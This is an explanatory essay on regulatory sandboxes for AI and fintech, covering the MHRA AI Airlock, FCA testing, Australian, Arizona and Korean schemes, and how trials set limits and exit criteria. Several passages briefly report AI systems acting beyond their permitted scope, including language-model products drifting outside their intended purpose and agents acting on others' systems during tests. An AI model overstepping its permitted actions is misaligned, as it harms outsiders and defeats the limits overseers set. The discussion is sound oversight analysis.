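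The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI that counts as a medical device. The pilot accepted five of 40 applicants, and four finished, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*. The second phase ran from April 2025 to May 2026, according to the web page for the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report*, although the report itself (2026) gives March as the end date. That phase accepted seven of 51 applicants and grouped them under three regulatory problems, so that different kinds of products faced the same question.

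The NHS's *Building on the spirit of exploration* described the planned second-phase tests as running in controlled environments "without impacting patients". Some products, including a weight-loss chatbot from the company Numan, went through simulation only, in which experts talked through scenarios in a workshop. Others, such as an NHS England tool that summarises patients' records when they leave hospital, were tested in more than one environment. The developers ran all the virtual and real-world tests and analysed the results themselves, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, so they were to some extent assessing their own products.

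One MHRA finding that bears directly on autonomy is that human oversight can weaken over time, because people who get used to an accurate system tend to check it less closely. Pennyworth's adviser overruled far fewer recommendations after the firm rewrote its faulty rule. This could be because the software improved or because the adviser was checking less carefully. To find out which, the regulator could mix some deliberately bad recommendations in with the real ones and see how many the adviser catches.

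The other finding is that products built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, may start doing things outside their intended purpose if they lack active guardrails. Tortus makes software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes, and the Airlock examined when such a product goes from taking notes to influencing the diagnosis. If autonomy is a set of permitted actions, a written permission has to be backed by something that stops the system from acting outside the set, or at least detects when it does.

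On 23 November 2026 the MHRA and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the NHS, launched an Airlock for AI in mental health, which is open for applications. The MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) leaves unclear whether patients will use the products during the tests. Many people already use AI for their mental health outside any trial. The announcement cites research in which 37% of adults had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Some of those chatbots may not count as medical devices.

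### Twenty-one firms, one model

All 21 organisations in the second Supercharged cohort can use Anthropic's Claude, including its coding tool, Claude Code. Suppose they all built their products on Claude. If every product did well, the regulator would have far fewer than 21 independent pieces of favourable evidence, because the products could share the same hidden faults.

Suppose any given model has a 10% chance of a fault that makes it read a customer's monthly income as annual when the customer phrases it in a certain way. If the 21 firms used 21 separately developed models, about two products on average would have the fault. There would be an 89% chance that at least one did, and the regulator could compare a faulty product with those that got the income right. If all the firms used the same model, the average would still be about two, but either all 21 products would have the fault or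 none would. If all 21 did, none would stand out, and tests that didn't include that phrasing would pass them all.

Statisticians can calculate how much precision such overlap removes. If *n* results all have the same variance and each pair has correlation *r*, their average is as precise as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent results. For 21 products, that is 21 independent results if the correlation is zero, 21 / 5 or about four if it is 0.2, and only one if it is one. The 0.2 is only an illustration, because nobody has published the real correlation for these firms.

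The real cohort is probably less uniform than this. The FCA says that Anthropic is providing Claude to speed up firms' development work, and a firm can write its software with Claude's help and then run the product on a different model, or on none. A shared coding assistant could still introduce similar bugs, but that is a weaker link than running on the same model. Firms also differ in their instructions to the model, their own data and their human checks, which makes their tests more independent. But they can all use the platform's synthetic datasets, and if those leave out some kind of customer, tests run only on them will all miss the same problem.

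When the firms in a cohort all build on one model, their successes count for less than they seem to, but the cohort may be quite good at spreading news of a failure. If one firm finds a fault in the model, the other 20 have good reason to look for it in their own products, and the cohort is a convenient place to warn them.

A regulator could allow for this by recording the model and version each product runs on, and counting evidence by model as well as by firm. It could also reserve some places for firms that use other models. The second cohort of AI Live Testing may already be varied, since the FCA describes its systems as diverse, ranging from AI agents to small language models and "neurosymbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. But systems of different types can still come from the same developer, so the regulator would need to know the underlying models to judge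 how independent the tests are.

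## How exposure is limited, and which harms the limits miss

After admitting a firm, a regulator has to decide how much harm the trial could do at worst. For Pennyworth, the invented robo-advice firm, the maximum seemed to be £1.5 million, based on 300 customers with up to £5,000 each. This calculation is a good starting point, but it relies on assumptions that many products don't meet.

### Five kinds of limit

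A regulator can limit how many people take part, how much money they put in (each and in total), which tasks the product performs, and how long the trial lasts. It can also require that customers be able to undo what the product has done. Pennyworth's trial is limited in the first four ways, to 300 customers, £5,000 stakes, a short list of funds and six months.

Reversibility gets less attention, but ending a trial ends customers' exposure only if they can get out of what they bought. Pennyworth's customers could sell their funds within days, though perhaps at a loss. If the firm had arranged 25-year mortgages instead, a customer with an unsuitable one might have been stuck with it for years after the six-month trial ended.

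Australia has close to a written rule on this. Its sandbox lets firms offer consumers "simple managed investment schemes". *INFO 248 Enhanced regulatory sandbox*, published by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, defines these as funds with at least 80% of their assets in bank accounts open to withdrawal within three months, or in investments the fund can sell at market value within 10 days. But the sandbox also allows superannuation, the Australian form of retirement saving, which most people can't touch until they retire.

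### Negotiated limits and fixed caps

The FCA sets limits separately for each test and writes them into the firm's plan. This lets it treat a savings app differently from a firm selling currency options to small businesses, but an applicant can't look up the limit beforehand.

Australia's 2016 scheme set fixed caps. A firm that met the conditions only had to notify the regulator, ASIC, before it started. The exemption lasted 12 months and allowed up to 100 retail clients (ordinary consumers rather than professional investors) and A$5 million of total exposure, according to Banking Day's *ASIC gets a bigger sandbox*. Only six firms had used it when law professor Hilary Allen reviewed the early schemes in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2019).

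In September 2020 the Australian government replaced this with a larger version. According to BIIA's *ASIC publishes guidance on enhanced regulatory sandbox for fintech businesses*, the new version doubled the time to 24 months and removed the cap on retail clients, but kept the A$5 million total. Firms may now also make loans of between A$2,000 and A$25,000 for up to four years. They still can't offer derivatives or margin loans (loans for buying investments).

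Arizona, the first American state with a sandbox, also wrote its caps into law. The figures below come from ASIC's guidance and the Arizona State Legislature's statute, *41-5605. Scope*.

| | FCA | Australia since 2020 | Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Set for each test | No cap | 10,000, or 17,500 if the firm shows adequate capital and controls |
| Money per person | Set for each test | A$10,000 in certain investments and payment products | Transfers: $2,500 each and $25,000 in all, or $15,000 and $50,000 if the firm shows adequate capital and controls. Consumer loans: $15,000 each and $50,000 in all |
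| Total money | Set for each test | A$5 million | No figure in the section on scope |
| Time | Six months in the early cohorts | 24 months | 24 months |

Australia's A$5 million limit could be reached by 500 people with A$10,000 each or by 50,000 people with A$100 each. Removing the cap on clients therefore let a trial reach more people without increasing the total money they could put in. Arizona's caps would let 10,000 customers each send $25,000 over two years, or $250 million altogether. Only money in transit is at risk at any moment, but if each customer had one $2,500 transfer under way, $25 million would be at risk, which few start-ups could repay. However, Arizona does tie its higher limits to a firm's capital.

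Few firms have used either scheme. In Australia, 19 had taken part by December 2025 and one had obtained a financial services licence, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Enhanced regulatory sandbox under review*. Hall & Wilcox's *ASIC’s regulatory sandbox* reports that an independent review delivered in May 2026 found the exposure limits held some firms back. The law firm Piper Alderman had made a similar point in its submission to the review, which it summarises in *Australian Government consults on the Enhanced Regulatory Sandbox*.

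I'd expect looser caps to help if that were the main obstacle, yet Arizona's haven't drawn a crowd.

 

In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), a follow-up to the earlier article, Allen counted one current sandbox participant in Arizona and 13 former ones from the previous five years. Arizona is a small market, so the comparison is rough.

In September 2026 the Australian government said it would repeal the sandbox legislation and adopt a more flexible model (Financial Standard's *Government backs Enhance Regulatory Sandbox overhaul*). The review had recommended tailoring relief to each firm, which is closer to the British approach. Tailored limits should suit more products, but firms will no longer be able to start testing just by checking the caps and notifying ASIC.

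### The FCA's safeguards

In its first two cohorts, the FCA used other safeguards as well as limits on volume. Some firms had penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. In most of the robo-advice trials, as in Pennyworth's, a qualified adviser checked the output. In one trial, the adviser sat with the customer and could correct the advice before the customer received it.

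One firm promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days or lend the customer 95% of the house's market value, interest-free. The FCA required the firm to hold enough money, on top of the legal minimum, to meet its outstanding promises.

Suppose the firm made this promise on 20 houses worth £250,000 each. It might expect two to miss the deadline and so expect to lend £475,000. But if the housing market froze and none sold, it would have to lend £4.75 million. A firm that held only enough capital for the expected number of failures would run out when customers most needed the loan.

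### A ceiling on direct loss

If a trial has *N* customers and each can lose at most *m*, their direct losses can't exceed *N* × *m*. The regulator can compare that ceiling with the money available to cover losses. If Pennyworth has £200,000 of capital, it could cover about 13% of its £1.5 million ceiling, or the entire stakes of 40 customers.

A regulator may reasonably object that diversified funds almost never fall to zero. If it takes 40% as the worst plausible loss, each customer could lose £2,000, and all 300 could lose £600,000 in total. Pennyworth's capital would then cover a third of the total, and the regulator could get full cover by cutting the trial to 100 customers. But the 40% is a judgement about markets, so actual losses could exceed £600,000.

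In Australia, ASIC generally expects firms to carry at least A$1 million of professional indemnity insurance, which pays when a firm's mistakes cost its clients money. That is a fifth of the A$5 million cap, so if a firm used its whole allowance and a breach of its duties cost clients more than 20% of their money, the minimum insurance would not cover the full loss.

The ceiling holds only if everyone who can lose is counted in *N*, nobody loses more than *m*, the firm keeps to its caps, and the calculation includes losses that appear later.

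The limit on each person's loss can easily fail. A Pennyworth customer who likes the recommendation might put another £40,000 into the same funds through a different broker. The trial's records would show £5,000 at risk, but bad advice would affect £45,000.

Australia's A$5 million cap has a similar gap for insurance, because it counts the premiums clients pay rather than the losses they could face if their cover is inadequate. Suppose an app recommends a home policy without flood cover, and the client pays A$1,500 for it. The policy uses up A$1,500 of the cap, but a flood could cost the client a A$600,000 house.

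Some harms don't fit the formula at all. If a customer's medical records leak, or an algorithm refuses them a loan because of their race, they may be seriously harmed without losing any of the money in the trial.

### Harm outside the trial

A trial can also harm people who never enrolled in it. Many people who sell a house in England are buying another at the same time, so one failed sale can cause others in the chain to fail. If the house-sale firm couldn't make its promised loan, its customer might have to abandon a purchase, and the seller of that second house might then be unable to buy a third. The sellers of the second and third houses never agreed to be in a trial. ASIC's compensation rules wouldn't help them, because the rules require compensation arrangements only for retail clients and borrowers.

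If a product deals with people who aren't its customers, the regulator should count everyone it can affect. If 300 customers each let an AI system write to 20 people on their behalf, the trial reaches up to 6,000 people besides the customers. The firm could carry liability insurance to cover harm to them, but first someone has to work out what a bad message could cost.

Harm can also appear after the trial. ASIC requires firms to keep their compensation arrangements and their membership of a complaints scheme for at least 12 months after the exemption ends, but a loan made in the last month of a trial can run for four years. If the borrower finds a problem in the third year, the firm may have closed and its insurance may have lapsed.

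The basic ceiling still holds when many customers lose money at once, because it already assumes that everyone loses everything. But capital or insurance set below the ceiling may not cover the losses, as with the 20 unsold houses. Such simultaneous losses are more likely with software than with human advisers, because one faulty rule gives every customer in the same position the same bad advice.

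Losses that hit many people together can also spread through the financial system. Allen thought a small consumer trial was unlikely to cause this, but warned that the full-scale version might, for instance if millions of people followed similar automated advice. She argued that regulators should stop a trial if it significantly increased the correlation among consumers' investments. A trial with a few large banks could affect the whole system immediately, so having few customers doesn't always make a trial safe.

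The ceiling also works only if the product stays within what the trial permits. If Pennyworth's software could reach customers' bank accounts, a £5,000 limit in the test plan wouldn't prevent it from moving £50,000. It would be safer to give each customer a separate account holding no more than £5,000 and let the software access only those accounts, so that the limit would hold even if the software did something the trial didn't permit.

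A similar barrier is harder to put around words. Air Canada's chatbot only answered questions, but it gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay compensation, as Allen recounts. An AI agent with internet access has many more ways to affect outsiders, and some agents have already acted on other people's systems during tests.

### Allen's criticism and the replies

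In 2019 Allen was cautious about financial sandboxes but didn't reject them. She conceded that short trials and selective admission would limit the harm, and recommended that no trial last more than a year. By 2025 she had become more critical. She mainly objects that a sandbox replaces general protections with special conditions that the firm helps to write. The firm may not understand the harm its product could do, and the regulator may lack the technical knowledge to challenge it.

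Allen also doubts that the time limit holds. She cites research by Doug Sarro, another law professor, on Canadian sandboxes for cryptocurrency trading platforms. When the trials ended, the platforms still couldn't comply with the ordinary rules. The regulators let the exemptions continue rather than enforce those rules, which would in effect have closed the businesses. Sarro also found that the regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled a familiar one or had already caused conspicuous harm.

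*The Sandbox Paradox* (Knight and Mitchell, 2020) describes a related worry that firms with less liability may take more risks with their customers. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that generally favours lighter regulation, replies that a well-run sandbox would admit only firms able to compensate consumers. *First in the Nation* (Watkins, Daniels and Slayton, 2018) defends Arizona's scheme by arguing that monitoring and stronger enforcement can protect consumers while the state lowers barriers to entry.

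Compensation works well for losses that the firm causes, can measure and can afford. It does much less for people outside the trial or for harm that appears after the firm has closed. Monitoring can help the regulator end a trial early if it is going wrong, but only if the regulator recognises the problem, and Sarro's findings give some reason to doubt that it will.

Allen's objection is weaker against the British scheme, where most rules stay in force during a trial. Even in Australia, firms without a licence must follow many of the rules on advice and on handling clients' money. The FCA's 2017 report counted it as a success that every test had followed the standard safeguards. That is reassuring about compliance, but it doesn't settle the objection, because it doesn't show how many customers lost money.

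Allen (2019) accepts in *Sandbox Boundaries* that weaker protection may be justifiable if regulators learn enough from working with the firms. This makes it hard to choose the size of a trial, because the limits that protect customers also reduce what anyone can learn.

### Small enough to be safe, large enough to learn from

Suppose Pennyworth's software gives dangerous advice to one customer in 1,000. If each customer has the same independent chance *p* of getting it, the probability of seeing at least one case among *n* customers is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. That probability is about 10% for the 100 clients of Australia's first scheme and 26% for Pennyworth's 300. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 customers.

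A trial in which no harm is seen can therefore mislead. If none of the 300 customers gets dangerous advice, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If Pennyworth then grew to 100,000 customers, up to 1,000 of them might get dangerous advice.

At £5,000 each, a trial with 3,000 customers would expose up to £15 million. The regulator could bring that back to £1.5 million by cutting the stake to £500. This is a good argument for Australia's decision to keep the cap on total money and drop the cap on clients. But people may answer twenty questions less carefully when only £500 is at stake, and the trial might miss problems that arise only with larger savings. Human review would also take more time. At ten minutes per recommendation, an adviser would need 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, to check all 3,000.

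An article on the legal site JD Supra advises regulators to use the "smallest statistically valid number of consumers". The principle is sound, but to set that number, the regulator first has to decide which failures the trial should be able to detect. Thirty people may be enough to show that a form is confusing, while detecting a rare and serious error may take thousands.

Allen adds that trial conditions may be too sanitized to show how a product works in the real market. One such condition is that Pennyworth's adviser stops customers from acting on bad recommendations.

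A firm may not even fill the places it has. The FCA found that some firms in its first two cohorts struggled to attract customers, especially smaller ones without an established customer base. It noted that weak demand can be a useful finding, but weak demand also leaves very little evidence about safety. If only 40 people sign up with Pennyworth, the trial has a one-in-three chance of revealing even an error that affects one customer in 100.

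Some start-ups found customers for their trials by working with a bank or insurer that already had them. The FCA reported that these partnerships worked well for both sides. But they change who is in the trial, since the partner's customers may be older, richer or more used to financial products than the people the start-up hopes to serve later.

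## How a trial ends, and who decides that it succeeded

When its six-month test ends, Pennyworth, the invented robo-advice firm, has up to 300 customers and a licence that covers only the test. Someone then has to decide what the firm may do next, using evidence that can't rule out rare errors.

### Five endings and three triggers

Most firms hope for full authorization. The regulator lifts the limits, and Pennyworth can advise anyone who wants to pay for it.

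The regulator could also widen the permission but keep some limits, for example by allowing 3,000 customers while still barring pension advice. South Korean regulators similarly removed a limit on how often customers in one trial could send remittances, Asia Economy reported. They gave another trial an extra year. An extension allows more time to collect evidence but postpones the decision.

Some firms redesign the product. About a third of the firms that tested in the FCA's first cohort significantly changed their business model before a wider launch, according to the FCA's 2017 report. A redesign can take a firm outside the regulator's authority if the new version no longer includes an activity that needs a licence.

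The last way a trial can end is withdrawal, under the exit plan agreed at the start. In its application guide, the FCA asks how the firm would treat customers who already have the product and handle their claims. Pennyworth might let its customers keep their funds, tell them it will no longer review its recommendations, and set money aside for complaints.

A trial can end in any of these ways because its time has run out, because it has met or missed a criterion set in advance, or because an official has judged the results good enough.

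A deadline keeps a trial from continuing indefinitely, but it ends good and bad trials alike. A fixed criterion leaves little room for lobbying, but it covers only what somebody thought of in advance. Suppose Pennyworth promised that its adviser would overrule no more than 2% of the software's recommendations, and the final figure is 1%. If all the overruled recommendations were for recently widowed customers, the software has a serious fault that the criterion missed. An official reading the case files might notice the pattern, but might also approve a firm with weak results because they like it.

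A trial can combine a deadline, a success criterion and an official's judgment. The trial must end by the deadline. The official can approve the product only if it met the criterion, and may refuse it even then.

It also matters what happens if nobody acts. Pennyworth's restrictions stay in place until the FCA removes them, so delay hurts the firm and protects the public. But if a company gives an AI system access to its bank account for a three-month trial and everyone forgets about it, the system will still have access in the fourth month. The access should therefore expire unless somebody renews it.

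### How an FCA test closes

After its test, a firm has three months to send the FCA its final report. Even if the test went well, the firm has to file a separate application, called a variation of permission, to lift the restrictions on its licence, according to the FCA.

The separate application makes sense because the FCA scaled its requirements to the test. Pennyworth showed that it could handle complaints from 300 people. It now has to show that it can do so for as many customers as it hopes to attract, and that it has enough money and staff to serve them. The firm could fail to qualify for a full licence even if its software passed the test.

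Some start-ups hit this problem before they could begin. They wanted to underwrite insurance themselves, but many could not meet the initial requirements for becoming an insurer. The FCA offered them the alternative of acting as intermediaries, with an established company doing the underwriting.

Most firms that got a restricted licence went on to a full one. The FCA also reported that 75% of the firms accepted into its first cohort completed their tests, and that around 90% of those were heading for a wider launch. These rates are high for something described as an experiment. They may reflect careful selection or lenient standards, and they don't show what result would have counted as a failure.

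### What firms told Deloitte about leaving

In their 2018 survey, the professional services firm Deloitte and Innovate Finance also asked firms about leaving the sandbox. Deloitte's *A journey through the FCA regulatory sandbox* describes interviews with "several" firms, mostly start-ups, from all four cohorts that the FCA had admitted by then. Some had finished and others were still testing. Deloitte quoted six firms by name but didn't publish the number of interviews or explain how it chose the firms. The survey is useful for identifying the kinds of problems firms had, but much less so for estimating how common they were.

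Firms found exit the least clear stage. Many had an official exit day, but a few had no clear "graduation day" or were still dealing with the sandbox team after submitting their final report. One blockchain start-up said it had submitted its report but had not yet moved to the FCA's normal authorization and supervision teams. Deloitte found unclear exits more often among the early cohorts and among firms in legal grey areas, and called for more clarity in its press release, *FCA's regulatory sandbox process brings benefits and challenges to participating firms* (2018). The FCA's current instructions at least set a deadline for the report and name the application that follows it.

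Some firms also wanted more time, or wanted the trial period to start only once they had their licence. If Pennyworth's six months began on admission, and it spent three months getting a licence and another month opening a bank account, it would have two months left to test with customers. The trial would end on schedule with a third of the planned evidence.

The survey found that firms were largely free to choose their own measures of success, and they normally picked business measures such as how many customers adopted the product or how easily they signed up. The FCA was willing to consider small changes to these measures during a test.

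Letting a firm set its own targets is reasonable if the firm wants to know whether it has a business. Pennyworth would like to know that 92% of savers finish its twenty questions. But that figure doesn't measure whether the advice was suitable, and a firm that can change its measure halfway through can drop one that is going badly. This freedom did limited damage because the FCA didn't have to grant a full licence to a firm that hit its own targets. Still, an outsider shouldn't read "successful test" as a finding that the product is safe.

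### South Korea, where success may need a new law

Pennyworth could aim for an existing licence, but Korean firms have often tested services that the law had no licence for, so even an excellent trial could not lead to ordinary permission until the rules changed.

The Korean financial sandbox opened in April 2019 under the Special Act on Support for Financial Innovation. The Financial Services Commission (FSC), the country's main financial regulator, designates a service and exempts it from particular requirements. The exemption lasts up to two years, and the FSC can extend it once by up to two more (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2026, in *Fintech 2026*). The firm must request the extension in writing at least three months before the exemption expires, and a committee reviews the request (IFLR, *South Korea*). In September 2021, for instance, the FSC gave six services two more years, including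 Shinhan Card's facial recognition payment system (FSC, 2021).

Four years can be too short to change a law. Since July 2021, a firm has been able to ask the authorities to revise the rule blocking it. If they agree, they can extend the exemption by up to 18 months, according to the FSC's *Government Approves Revised Law to Support Innovative Financial Services* (2021). Asia Economy reported that this extra time comes as six months plus two further six-month extensions.

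| Stage | Longest duration | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First exemption | 2 years | 2 years |
| One extension | 2 years | 4 years |
| Extra time while the authorities revise the rule | 18 months | 5 years 6 months |

The law treats the exemption as unexpired during the extra time, which lasts until the new rule takes effect. Without this extension, a firm could have to close while waiting for a change in the law that the authorities had already agreed to make. If the authorities decide against a change, the firm gets no extra time and must comply with the ordinary rules or stop.

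The lawyer Park Gyu-hong argues in *한국형 규제샌드박스 제도 도입경위 및 동향* that a law embodies a social agreement, so the benefit to society has to be proved before legislators change it. This is harder than showing that a product works. A trial may satisfy a few thousand customers, but the new rule will also apply to people who never chose the service and to companies that never took part in the trial.

### Lucentblock's successful trial

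Lucentblock, a Korean start-up founded in 2018, let people buy and sell small stakes in commercial property. According to *Pioneer to outsider* (Lee, 2026), it attracted 500,000 customers and raised about 30 billion won (roughly $23 million) through its platform. Trust companies held the buildings and issued certificates to investors, while Lucentblock found the investors and ran the trading. Lee reports that this arrangement has become the industry standard.

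The authorities created a formal licence for such trading platforms, but in autumn 2025 they decided to license no more than two operators, chosen by score. Lucentblock had to compete with two consortia, one that included the Korea Exchange and more than 20 securities firms, and another led by the trading platform Nextrade. On 13 February 2026 the FSC gave preliminary approval to both consortia and rejected Lucentblock.

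Lucentblock has since suspended new transactions. It still pays dividends and manages the property for existing customers. They have kept their income but apparently lost the platform's market for selling their stakes, so the withdrawal protected them only partly. This differs from an ordinary failed trial because the service passed, even though the firm that tested it did not.

The FSC's scores for the firms diverged on capital, business plans and governance, according to Park in *Fractional investment license mentioned by President Lee*. The FSC had reason to consider these, since a national trading platform needs an operator that won't collapse, but a trial of fractional property investment mainly tests other things. If capital was going to matter so much, the regulator should have told firms at the start how much they would need, when they could still have looked for richer partners or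 stayed out.

Lucentblock's chief executive, Huh Se-young, disputes the decision, saying that the FSC set the limit of two operators in a briefing instead of through a formal vote, and that it ignored the Special Act's promise of exclusive operating rights for successful innovators. The second complaint looks weaker because, according to Ji-young Lee in DigitalToday, exclusive rights currently begin only after a firm has obtained its formal licence, which Lucentblock never did. Huh also points to Article 21 of the Act, which lets a sandbox firm apply for a formal licence (이데일리's *"7년 생고생 성과를 대형거래소에"…루센트블록 탈락 논란 도마* (2026)) but doesn't guarantee that it will get one.

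Other pioneers of fractional investing have done worse. Kasa Korea, the first Korean company to offer fractional property investment, closed its service on 10 August 2026, and Funble went bankrupt in July, according to *4년 실증 끝 '퇴출'… 제도화 문턱서 무너진 혁신 스타트업* (유, 2026). Kasa closed even though it had joined one of the large consortia. An investment slump also hurt the whole industry, so the closure and bankruptcy can't be blamed on the licensing process alone.

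The FSC announced reforms in June 2026. Until now, it has typically waited until three years and nine months into a four-year trial to review whether to change a rule, so firms operate for almost the entire trial without knowing whether the rule will change. The FSC wants to hold the review as early as the first year, assess results annually and publish guidelines for ending a service. It is also considering extra points or a faster licensing process for firms with good results. Asia Economy's *FSC to Grant Exclusive Operation Rights Immediately Upon Fintech Sandbox Designation* quotes the FSC's chairman, Lee Eogwon, admitting that the sandbox has shown limitations in moving innovative firms into the regular system.

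A bill introduced on 3 September would allow a sandbox firm that failed to meet the licensing requirements one more extension of up to six months to meet them. The authorities would also have to consider the firm's safety record, its number of users and its part in opening up the market.

An earlier review is clearly an improvement. Extra points in the licensing contest are harder to defend, because they would make admission to the sandbox more valuable and put a rival that the FSC had turned away years before at a disadvantage.

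### What an exit criterion needs

Lucentblock learned how the regulator would choose winners only when the trial was nearly over. Setting an exit criterion in advance avoids this. The criterion needs a measure, a threshold, a sample size, a comparison and a named person or body to decide whether the trial succeeded.

The FCA's application guide requires much of the information needed to judge whether a trial succeeded. Applicants have to describe their hypothesis, the results they expect, their quantitative measures, the number of customers and the "counterfactuals" they will compare the results with, meaning what would have happened without the product. The guide doesn't require them to specify which result would count as failure. The FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters* adds that a test should be long enough, and include enough customers, to produce statistically relevant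 data.

Suppose a company has an AI system that reads suppliers' invoices, matches them with orders and proposes payments. A clerk approves each payment. The company wants to let the system make some of them alone, and a manager writes this criterion:

> The system may pay invoices without approval once it has shown 99% accuracy in a three-month trial.

The criterion doesn't define "accuracy", so misreading a date and sending £80,000 to a fraudster might each count as one error. It doesn't set a sample size either, so 99 correct invoices out of 100 would be enough. It also doesn't require a comparison with the clerks, who may get 99.7% right, or specify who decides whether the trial succeeded.

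The word "once" also lets a system pass by luck. A system with a true accuracy of only 97% has about a 19% chance of getting at least 99 right in a batch of 100. If the manager checks a fresh batch each month and stops as soon as one passes, the chance of passing within three months rises to 48%.

A better criterion is longer:

> The system may pay invoices of up to £2,000 from existing suppliers without a clerk's approval if auditors find no more than three wrong payments among the first 3,000 such payments it proposes from 1 March. A wrong payment goes to the wrong supplier, is for the wrong amount, repeats an earlier payment or covers goods that never arrived. Last year, clerks made nine wrong payments per 3,000. The head of internal audit will decide by 30 September. Without a decision by then, the trial ends and clerks continue to approve every payment.

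The criterion counts the payments the system proposes, because a system could avoid every wrong payment by referring all invoices to a clerk. It also specifies which additional actions the system could take if it met the criterion. Clerks would still handle larger invoices and new suppliers.

The threshold of three comes from comparing the system with the clerks. If the system were as error-prone as they are, it would make nine wrong payments on average and have only about a 2% chance of making three or fewer. If its true error rate were one in 2,000, it would pass about 93% of the time. A system with one error in 1,000, a third of the clerks' rate, would still fail about 35% of the time. The company could reduce that risk by auditing a larger sample. These figures assume that errors are independent. If one supplier's odd invoice layout caused an error every time, the result would depend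 heavily on how many invoices that supplier sent.

Even this criterion has a gap, since 3,000 ordinary invoices may not include a single fraudulent one. The auditors could add 50 convincing fakes and require the system to refuse them all. A system that passed could still pay up to about 6% of such fakes, at the 95% confidence level, but that is much better than no evidence. The criterion should also name the version of the system under test, because the results may not apply if the vendor replaces the model behind it.

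### Whether the regulator is a good judge

The head of internal audit can fairly decide whether an AI system's trial succeeded because other people bought the system and run it. A sandbox regulator has a bigger stake in the result. It chose the firm, helped design the test and spent months advising on it, so a failure may reflect badly on its own judgement.

The regulator may also have a duty to promote the industry. In *The Evolution of the FCA Sandbox*, McKee and Troullinou (2022) approvingly describe the sandbox as one of the FCA's main tools for supporting innovation and so meeting its duty to promote competition. The FCA also has a secondary objective on growth and international competitiveness and must report on it to Parliament, as it did in its *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective report 2024/25* (2025). The FCA lists "supporting growth" first among its priorities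 for 2025 to 2030.

The worry is regulatory capture, in which an agency gradually comes to serve the companies it is supposed to oversee. Allen objects that firms help write the conditions of their own trials, which is one way this could happen. The closest thing to evidence of capture at the end of a trial is Sarro's finding that Canadian regulators let cryptocurrency platforms keep their exemptions afterward. This doesn't prove capture, since a regulator might honestly conclude that the old rules didn't suit the product, but a trial is a test only if it can end in refusal.

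The FCA can reply that growth is only its secondary objective and that protecting consumers is a main one. Promoting competition also differs from pleasing the industry, because established banks may not want new rivals. A panel of senior officials decides on admission, rather than a single enthusiastic case officer. The FCA also rejects most applicants, but it may be less strict at the end of a trial, when officials know the firm and its customers may object to losing the product.

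Another weakness is that the regulator depends on the firm's data. In the FCA's sandbox the firm finds the customers, runs the test and writes the final report, whereas under the EU AI Act the authority writes the exit report. Suppose 15 of Pennyworth's customers got confused and gave up halfway through the twenty questions. If the firm left them out of its report as "incomplete", the product would look better to the regulator than it was. The FCA could solve much of this problem by receiving the full record of every session as it happens and by choosing the adviser who checks the recommendations, even if Pennyworth pays the adviser.

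### Admission as a seal of approval

The FCA tells applicants that it can't endorse their business, and it counts a request for "kite-marking" (a British term for an official quality mark) against them. But the impression of endorsement also helps the FCA, because one aim of the sandbox was to help firms raise money. The 2017 report says that at least 40% of the firms that completed testing in the first cohort received investment during or after their tests. It lists this as an indicator of success and says that the FCA's oversight gives investors a degree of reassurance. A case study in the FCA's 2026 *Innovation Insights* mentions that Amplifi, which uses AI to make financial disclosures clearer, raised about £2.7 million after working with the FCA's innovation services.

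Some of that reassurance is deserved. One firm said that its continuous dialogue with the FCA had led it to develop more rigorous policies, and an investor may reasonably value those. But for the first seven cohorts, the FCA's public list gives each firm's name and a description of its product, not whether the firm gained a full licence, changed its plans or withdrew. The page does advise readers to check the official register of authorized firms. Adding the outcome of each test would help investors more than adding another disclaimer.

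### Outside reviewers, published results and the power to revoke

In South Korea, an independent external committee evaluated the three applicants for the trading licences, but the matter did not reach the agenda of an FSC meeting in January 2026, which DigitalToday called extremely unusual. Nextrade's consortium received conditional approval in February. Huh had accused Nextrade of obtaining Lucentblock's confidential information during partnership talks and then applying for a licence itself. The FSC said it would pause its full licensing review of the consortium if the competition authority opened an investigation, according to The Korea Times' *Nextrade, Korea Exchange consortia win nod for STO platforms* (2026).

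Outside reviewers can keep an agency from judging its own work, but they couldn't settle this dispute because Huh objected to the contest itself as well as to the scores. Reviewers are more useful if they also approve the criteria before the trial begins. They should include people with relevant professional expertise, who may otherwise object only after the trial has started, as a state licensing board did with Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals.

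Publishing a trial's results lets anyone check the regulator's judgement. Firms in the Deloitte survey asked the FCA to share its lessons and to publish anonymised versions of the guidance it gave participants. A-Team Insight reported that the FCA has promised a public evaluation after each AI Live Testing cohort, which lasts roughly twelve months. The regulator should also publish each exit criterion before the test starts. Otherwise a firm could measure ten things and report only the three that went well, and readers couldn't know about the other seven.

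The power to revoke a permission limits the harm from a mistaken approval. The FSC plans to create grounds for withdrawing a designation if the firm doesn't launch its service within a certain period. Withdrawal is easy in that case because an unlaunched service has no customers. Lucentblock, by contrast, had 500,000 customers, and seven members of the National Assembly raised concerns about how the regulators had treated it. A regulator that waits until a product is popular may still have the legal power to withdraw permission, but will find it much harder to use.

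The company could cancel the invoice AI's access to the bank account in an afternoon. But somebody would have to pay the suppliers the next morning, so the company also needs to keep enough clerks who remember how to do it.

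## The AI regulatory sandboxes of the EU AI Act

Pennyworth, the invented robo-advice firm, needed a full licence from the regulator at the end of its trial, but a company that sells AI software in the EU usually doesn't need one. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, follows the approach the EU uses for the safety of products such as toys and lifts. The company that develops the product, called the provider, checks it against set requirements, declares that it complies and puts a CE mark on it. For some products, an outside body must also check. As Ahern notes, the Act didn't adopt a scheme in which a public authority evaluates and authorizes each high-risk system.

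A sandbox under this law therefore can't end in the kind of authorization the FCA grants. Under an authority's supervision, the provider prepares to meet the ordinary requirements.

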